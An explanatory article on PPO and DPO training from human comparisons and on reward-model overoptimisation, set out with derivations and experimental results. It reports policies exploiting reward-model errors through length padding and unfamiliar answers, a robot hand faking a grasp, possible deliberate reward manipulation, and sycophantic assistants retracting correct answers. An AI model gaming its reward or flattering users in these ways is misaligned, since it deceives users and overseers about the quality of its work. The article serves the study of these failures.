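# Annotation cost and reward hacking in PPO and DPO pipelines that depend on learned reward models

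## How do PPO and DPO turn human comparisons into training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text, but this training alone does not make its answers useful. Nobody has a formula for a useful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a numerical score called the reward to them, and adjust the model so that its answers earn a higher reward.

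Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two algorithms for training a language model on human comparisons. PPO works by trial and error against a separate reward model, while DPO builds the reward into the language model itself. In both, the reward is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. A strongly optimised model can learn to exploit errors in that estimate, and developers often respond by paying for more comparisons, so reward hacking and annotation cost are hard to discuss separately.

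### From a choice to a score

A comparison, or label, is one judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert gives an example in which one answer is just "Paris" and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the longer one. Real records contain little more than that. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts. Each of the roughly 93,000 training records contains a post, two sampled summaries, which models produced them, and the rater's choice, sometimes with a note or a confidence level.

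Annotators often give finer judgments than the training uses. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but as Lambert explains, almost everyone reduces the grade to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Rankings are also reduced to pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

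A choice is a single bit, and training needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

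Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen by the judge. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers.

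The reward model that estimates these scores is itself a language model with its last layer swapped. In place of probabilities for the next token, the new layer outputs one number for the whole prompt and answer, usually read off at the final token. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all comparisons of

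$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ the reward model's parameters. Suppose the model already scores the longer Paris answer 1 point above the short one. It predicts the annotator's choice with 73% probability and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round the prediction is 27%, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong. The label carries no reason with it. Whether the annotator liked the date, the landmark or simply the extra words, the loss is the same.

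### The shared objective

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. A frozen copy of it becomes the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The model in training is the policy, $\pi$: a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. PPO and DPO pursue the same goal for it,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

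which is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: sample answers from the policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 2 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about seven times as probable as it was under the reference.

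The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a move of 10 nats from the reference policy cancels one point of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

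### The PPO loop

PPO normally keeps four models in memory. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists them as the policy (the "actor"), the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model (the "critic"), which starts as a copy of the reward model and predicts how much reward an answer will earn. Only the policy and the value model change during training.

Each round begins with a batch of prompts, which need no human labels, and the policy samples an answer to each. Three models then score the answers, in the order *HetRL* (2025) describes. The reference policy computes each token's probability, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the value model estimates values.

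Suppose an answer scores 2.0, and the policy gives it a log-probability 3 nats above the reference policy's. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.7. In practice, training applies the penalty token by token. If the value model predicted 1.2, the reward is 0.5 higher than expected. This difference is the advantage, $A$, and the update makes the answer more probable if $A$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The prediction is needed because a raw score is hard to interpret. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of 10 could be good or bad depending on what was normal for that prompt.

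The last step updates both trained models. The value model moves toward the returns that actually came in. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the answer at the start of the round. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good answer has become 1.2 times as probable as it was when sampled, pushing it further brings no gain. This clipping is what keeps PPO's steps small, and it is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round. The KL penalty discourages distance from the original reference policy, however many rounds it took to get there.

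The loop then repeats with new answers from the updated policy. In a small-scale example, *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) sampled 256 answers per round, made four updates on them, and trained for 3,000 steps. PPO normally uses four separate models, but their policy and value model shared most of their layers. A variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the value model and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers.

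### The DPO derivation

Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the shared objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The trouble is $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and nobody can afford to compute it. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

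$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice, and the result is the DPO loss:

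$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the reward-model loss from before with one substitution. Where the reward model's score stood, there is now

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy. The substitution loses nothing in principle: Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function compatible with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form, differing at most by a constant for each prompt.

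With an implicit reward at $\beta = 0.1$, predicting the annotator's choice with 73% probability requires a gap of 10 nats between the two log-ratios, so the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must grow about 22,000-fold. This change is spread over many tokens. The summaries in the Reddit data have a median length of around 30 tokens, so a shift of about a sixth of a nat per token, up for the chosen summary and down for the rejected one, is enough.

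Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly. Training requires the policy and a reference policy, but no separate reward model, value model or sampling. The lack of sampling is the main practical difference from PPO. PPO uses the comparisons once, to fit a reward model, and then applies that model to answers no annotator has seen, whereas plain DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset. The two methods have the same optimum in theory, but they may not reach the same policy with finite data.

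The answers in a public dataset often come from a model that the developer does not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference policy.

### Best-of-n

There is also a way to use a reward model without training the policy at all. Sample $n$ answers from the reference policy, score them, and keep the highest. Researchers like best-of-$n$ as a laboratory tool because one dial, $n$, controls how hard the selection presses on the reward, and because the divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula:

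$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy can be derived from ranks. Each answer has a percentile $u$, its rank by reward among the reference policy's answers. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, while for the best of $n$ it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-$n$ answers, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, this equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

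The formula gives 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went up to $n = 60{,}000$, which gives only 10 nats. Growth is logarithmic, so each doubling of $n$ adds at most about 0.7 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples one draws, the distance from the reference can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is the distance when the better output is always chosen, but the formula keeps growing. The rank argument fails there because identical samples tie. The formula is nearly right when repeats are very unlikely. For $n = 1{,}000$, it is safe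 if every answer has a probability far below one in a million. Long free-form answers often meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

### Where a learned reward enters a DPO pipeline

The DPO loss does not use a reward model, but a learned reward can still enter a DPO pipeline in three distinct roles.

In DPO, the policy and the reference policy together define an implicit reward, so it is always present. Errors in this reward come from the comparisons and from how the policy generalises beyond them.

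A reward model can also replace the human annotator. The developer samples new pairs of answers and uses the model to label which answer in each pair is better. Rafailov and colleagues did a version of this in their first experiment, where the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier labelled the pairs. They also used the classifier to measure success, so its labels were correct by definition. In practice, a model's labels can be wrong, and those errors then become part of the training data. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes pipelines that add an AI evaluator to DPO-style training in this way.

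A reward model used as a filter determines which data gets into training. A developer might discard pairs whose two scores nearly tie, or keep only answers that score above some threshold. The best-known related example is Meta's Llama 2, though it is not a DPO case. Beirami and colleagues mention that it was fine-tuned further on the winners of best-of-$n$ selection. A filter's mistakes are harder to spot than a judge's because they consist of missing examples.

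### Proxy reward and gold reward

A call centre that wants to solve customers' problems might pay its staff by the number of calls they close per hour. At first, staff close more calls by chatting less and looking things up faster, and more customers get help. Once the easy improvements run out, someone discovers that hanging up on a difficult caller also closes the call. Calls closed per hour keep rising, while the number of solved problems levels off and then drops.

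In this example, calls per hour are the proxy reward, the score being optimised, and solved problems are the gold reward, which the score is meant to represent. Hanging up is reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the job better. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for the stage where more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The general adage is Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

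In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's score, or the implicit reward under DPO, and the gold reward is what people would actually prefer. Measuring the gold reward takes many new human judgments, so experimenters usually substitute another model's score. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled the pairs used to train smaller reward models, and its score served as the gold reward. This gold reward is exact by construction, but it doesn't measure what people prefer. Fu and Xue used a looser substitute, a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller models it was used to check. Any quirk in those comparisons could skew the scores of both, and the gap between their scores would then understate the gap between the proxy and what people prefer.

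## Why does a model learn to exploit its reward model?

Training makes high-scoring answers more probable, and an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so any method that raises it favours overrated answers along with good ones. A policy can therefore exploit a reward model without representing anything about it. The resulting harm depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed and whether they stay the same size as the policy changes.

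### Selection on error

Start with the mildest case, in which each answer's proxy reward is its gold reward plus an error that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Measure both parts from their averages under the reference policy, so that both have mean zero, and let both follow normal distributions. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward $p$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid \text{proxy}=p] \;=\; p\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

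The fraction is the slope of a regression line that predicts gold reward from proxy reward. The slope is the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the proxy. The covariance is Var(gold), because independent noise adds nothing to it, and the proxy's variance is the sum in the denominator.

If quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better. In this simple case, using better data to halve the noise variance raises the fraction to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. If all the noise came from averaging too few independent judgments, halving its variance would take twice as many labels.

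Best-of-$n$ sampling selects the answer with the highest proxy reward, which can overstate the answer's gold reward. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the gold reward and the reward model's noise both have variance 1, the selected answer has a proxy reward of about 4.58 and an expected gold reward of 2.29. Halving the noise variance lowers the proxy reward to 3.97 but raises the expected gold reward to 2.65. A more accurate reward model can therefore select a better answer with a lower proxy reward, which is one reason not to compare training runs by their proxy rewards.

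Independent normal noise in the reward model wastes part of the optimisation but doesn't make the answers worse. However large the noise is, a rise in proxy reward still predicts a rise in gold reward, though a smaller one. Gao and colleagues, who prove this, call the effect regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept climbing, which independent normal noise can't cause.

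### Errors that grow on unfamiliar answers

Gold reward can fall simply because the reward model's errors are larger for some answers than for others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a small example in which gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores an answer perfectly if its gold reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2 if it is inside. Its scores are correct on average at every level of gold reward.

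Among answers with a proxy reward above 1, the average gold reward is 0.74, and 42% have a gold reward above 1. Among answers with a proxy reward above 3, the average gold reward drops to 0.34, and fewer than 3% have a gold reward above 1. This happens because answers good enough to pass the higher threshold without a positive error are rare, while mediocre answers are common and some of them have large positive errors.

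A real reward model's errors probably depend most on how familiar an answer is. The reward model is trained on comparisons of a particular model's answers, and its scores are most reliable on similar answers. Optimisation then moves the policy away from those answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, the reward model may learn to favour longer answers even at lengths that no annotator has seen.

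An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a peak. Suppose an answer $x$ hundred words long has a gold reward of $4x - x^2$, which is highest at 200 words. The labelled answers run from 50 to 150 words, where each extra hundred words adds about 2 points on average. A reward model that can learn only a straight line will learn roughly that slope. Lengthening an answer from 100 to 200 words then raises the proxy reward by 2 points and the gold reward by 1. Going from 200 to 300 words raises the proxy reward by another 2 points but lowers the gold reward by 1. More labels between 50 and 150 words would help the model estimate the slope more precisely, but its proxy reward would still keep rising past 200 words.

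*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that, even with unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's answers, the reward model converges only to the best available fit on those answers. A later policy needs the best fit on its own answers, which is usually a different reward model. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, so it would not apply to a perfectly flexible model with unlimited labels. With limited labels, even a flexible model has little to learn from where the data are sparse. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same weakness in reward models that developers train once and then leave fixed.

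Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the drift. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on the labels. Each proxy also learned to predict the next token in the labelled answers. A new answer counted as "supported" if it contained no token that this prediction ruled out. The researchers paired the answers that policies produced during reinforcement learning with the starting model's answers to the same prompts.

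The proxy picked the same winner as the gold model 75.91% of the time on supported answers, about as often as on held-out test pairs, and 58.10% of the time on unsupported answers, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on.

The gap probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity alone. Unsupported answers come disproportionately from late in training, when the policy has already been optimized for high proxy scores. That optimization favors answers the reward model overrates, which also lowers the agreement. The gold model may also have been scoring answers far from its own training data. Still, the gap is in the direction the distribution-shift account predicts, and the reward model was close to useless on a kind of answer that became more common as training continued.

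### Heavy-tailed errors

Reward model errors that are unrelated to quality can also cancel the benefit of optimisation if their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the probability that the reward model's error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one in a billion of the reference policy's answers has an error above 1,000. If a policy produces such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise copies the reference policy, its average proxy reward rises by more than 1 point, while its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.013 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty subtracts about a thousandth of a point. Gold reward hardly changes, because 999 answers in 1,000 still come from the reference policy and the rest are no better than average. A policy that produces errors above a million one time in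 a million gets the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003 nats.

If reward-model errors are normally distributed, a policy must diverge far from the starting model to exploit the extreme ones. Errors above 10 standard deviations have a probability of about $10^{-23}$, so producing them one time in ten adds about 5 nats of KL divergence and raises the average proxy reward by only about 1 point. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, but no more gold reward than the starting model. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and gold reward has no ceiling, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

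Such policies exist under the theorem, but training might never find one. The researchers therefore looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, but its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify. A search for extreme scores found a string that scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average. The string was so improbable that producing it one time in a hundred would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points.

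Heavy tails are therefore more a risk for future reward models than an explanation of the declines experimenters have already seen. Kwa and colleagues think Gao and colleagues' result came from a dependence between error and quality, in which whatever gives an answer a large error may also make the answer worse. They allow that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavy tails even though the open ones did not.

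### The founding measurement

Developers had often noticed overoptimisation before 2022, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ or PPO with no KL penalty. They scaled gold reward so that the initial policy's average was 0 and the variance was 1.

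One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At 30,000 samples the winner was an answer about potholes, and gold reward was back up to 0.55. Single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves are

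$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that differ between methods and reward models.

Under best-of-$n$ sampling, gold reward peaks where its derivative, $a - 2bd$, is zero. This happens at $d = a/2b$, where the peak height is $a^2/4b$. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats, or roughly the best of 150 samples. Gold reward returns to its starting level at $d = 4$, which is 16 nats.

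For reinforcement learning, the derivative $a - b\log d - b$ is zero at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the curve peaks at a height of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The curve returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times as far in $d$ and about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the corresponding factor in KL divergence is 4, so the decline after the peak is more gradual under reinforcement learning.

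Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removes that problem but gave worse predictions at larger distances.

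The square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale for the gains in reward. Shifting a normal distribution upward by $m$ standard deviations produces a KL divergence of $m^2/2$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ nats corresponds to a shift of $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that no policy can achieve a larger gain at the same KL divergence when gold rewards are normally distributed.

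Proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to $d$, and Gao and colleagues use this to interpret the constants $a$ and $b$. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $a$ to regressional Goodhart, the share of each gain that was only noise. They attribute most of $b$, which eventually lowers gold reward, to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. This interpretation fits the curves, but the experiment did not test it separately.

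Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Under reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The peak's location depends exponentially on $a/b$, so a modest fall in $b$ moves the peak to a much higher KL divergence. If $a/b$ rises from 2 to 3 with $a$ fixed, the peak comes at 7.4 times the KL divergence and is 1.8 times as high. More comparisons also raised gold reward, though the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data.

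Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

Best-of-$n$ and PPO also use KL divergence very differently. Best-of-$n$ only picks among answers sampled from the initial policy. In PPO, each step builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO therefore needed far more KL divergence both to improve and to overoptimise, so a KL divergence of 10 nats is not comparable between the two methods. When gold reward was plotted against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold reward.

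### The KL penalty and early stopping

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, gold reward at a given KL divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence. They described the effect as "akin to early stopping", because stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have given the same gold reward. The penalty did raise proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Proxy reward doesn't show when gold reward has peaked, so finding the right time to stop takes fresh judgments of the policy's answers.

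They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and they had left most of PPO's at their defaults. PPO's clipping further complicates the result because it also slows the policy's drift from the initial model. In their runs, clipping seemed to limit overoptimisation better than the explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why.

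Later evidence on the penalty is divided. Dai and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that gold reward rose consistently only near the starting policy, which fits the original result. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that the penalty in a modified form of DPO also acted much like early stopping. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says instead that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance but requires more training steps.

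The most direct challenge comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one experiment, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and, at fixed intervals, replaced the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, this is equivalent to using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so $k$ rounds lead to the same optimum as one round at $\beta/k$. In practice, a 1-billion-parameter model earned more gold reward for its KL divergence with resets than with any fixed penalty. It won 78.1% of comparisons against reference summaries, compared with 62.2% with a tuned fixed penalty. Resets also improved two of the other three models, and the third performed about the same.

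Two policies at the same distance from the starting policy can differ in gold reward, depending on how training got them there. Ackermann and colleagues tracked the reward model's loss on the policy's current answers. After each reset, proxy reward climbed quickly, and the loss fell only after proxy reward had levelled off. The reward model's accuracy evidently depends on more than distance from the labelled answers. Their explanation is that the worst exploits are narrow spikes in the reward, where a small change in the answer greatly changes the score, and that training longer between resets moves the policy towards flatter regions.

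In their second experiment, they trained chat models with and without a KL penalty and applied early stopping to every run. If the penalty were only a form of early stopping, the two groups should have performed equally well. The penalised models had higher win rates at all three sizes (16.9% against 12.8%, 27.6% against 21.7%, and 52.8% against 44.2%).

That is good evidence against treating "only early stopping" as a general rule, but it does not overturn Gao and colleagues' measurement. The newer runs used a variant of GRPO with one update per batch, so they had no clipping to restrain the policy. An explicit penalty may add little when clipping already provides much of the restraint, so it may have mattered more in these runs. The penalised runs also benefited from a search for the best penalty strength. The same model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the preference labels and judged the final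 answers.

### A gold reward that is also a model

Gao and colleagues used gold and proxy reward models from the GPT-3 family, and caution that such models may be substantially correlated. As with Fu and Xue's judge, errors that the two models share would go unnoticed, so human ratings might peak earlier than the gold reward did.

The labels were also cleaner than human ones. The answer with the higher gold score was always labeled the better one, even when the two scores nearly tied, whereas human annotators disagree on close pairs. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random according to the size of the score difference, got noisier results, and went back to the fixed rule. In the noisy-label runs of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a third of the labels differed from their noiseless versions.

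Human labels introduce an error that this design can't contain, because annotators sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier robotics experiment in which human feedback taught a robotic hand to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A reward model that predicted those judgments perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

They also considered their policies too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, a behavior that Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy calls adversarial Goodhart. They expect that the curves may break down for policies capable of it.

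## What errors does an exploited reward model leave in the finished model?

A policy that has passed its peak gold reward usually still writes fluent answers, but it tends to write too much, back down when a user objects, or argue persuasively for something false. Buying more comparisons removes some of these habits, but not those that both the annotators and the reward model prefer.

### Shared biases and reward-model quirks

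Suppose annotators care about an answer's quality, $q$, but also favour some irrelevant feature, $f$, by an amount $b$. The feature might be agreement with the user. Their choices then follow

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big((q_1 - q_2) + b\,(f_1 - f_2)\big).$$

The scores that best predict these choices are $q + bf$, and with limited data the reward model learns only an estimate of $b$. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the error of that estimate. If the annotators' true bias is 0.2, the estimate might tighten from 0.2 ± 0.1 to 0.2 ± 0.05, but it doesn't move towards zero. More labels from the same annotators therefore make the reward model reproduce their shared bias more accurately.

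A quirk is a preference in the reward model that annotators don't share, such as the straight-line reward model's preference for length past 200 words. Annotators would have rejected the 300-word answer had they seen it, so ordinary comparisons can remove a quirk if they cover the answers where it appears. Many real errors are only partly quirks, because annotators have a slight preference and the reward model has a much stronger version of it.

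### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's success came from longer answers. They trained reward models on three datasets and optimised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, with preferences taken from upvotes instead of annotators. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, each with a better and a worse version that a language model was instructed to write. After PPO, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

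To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so about 2% of the gain came from anything other than length. This non-length share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because PPO had lengthened the answers so much that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the non-length share was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

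Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with a learned reward, and it did slightly better than the learned-reward policy on the other two datasets. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight samples won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. The researchers guess that the KL penalty discourages padding with repetition, so the policy has to fill the extra space with description.

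Annotators mildly preferred longer answers, which won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. These correlations aren't on the same scale as the win rates, since a reward model that had learned only length could have a correlation of 1 and still predict only 55.7% of the WebGPT choices. The actual WebGPT model predicted 61.5%, so its high correlation seems to reflect how little it had learned besides length. Its training history also suggests this, because it stayed unsure about most pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

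The human labels did not require the reward model to favor length so strongly. Adding artificial pairs, in which an answer to the right prompt beat an answer to some other prompt, lowered the correlation with length on WebGPT to 0.35 and raised accuracy slightly, to 62.5%, without any new human judgments. But discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often lowered accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so length had supplied much of what the reward model could use on that dataset.

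The effect persists with newer open models. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran PPO on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Average answer length rose from 138–148 tokens to 331–346, or to 254–271 with a KL penalty. Overlap with reference summaries also improved, by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale, so the extra text added some value, but not much for answers more than twice as long. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and we can't infer from these figures how wordy a frontier assistant is.

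### Flattery

Sycophancy is seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, when the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

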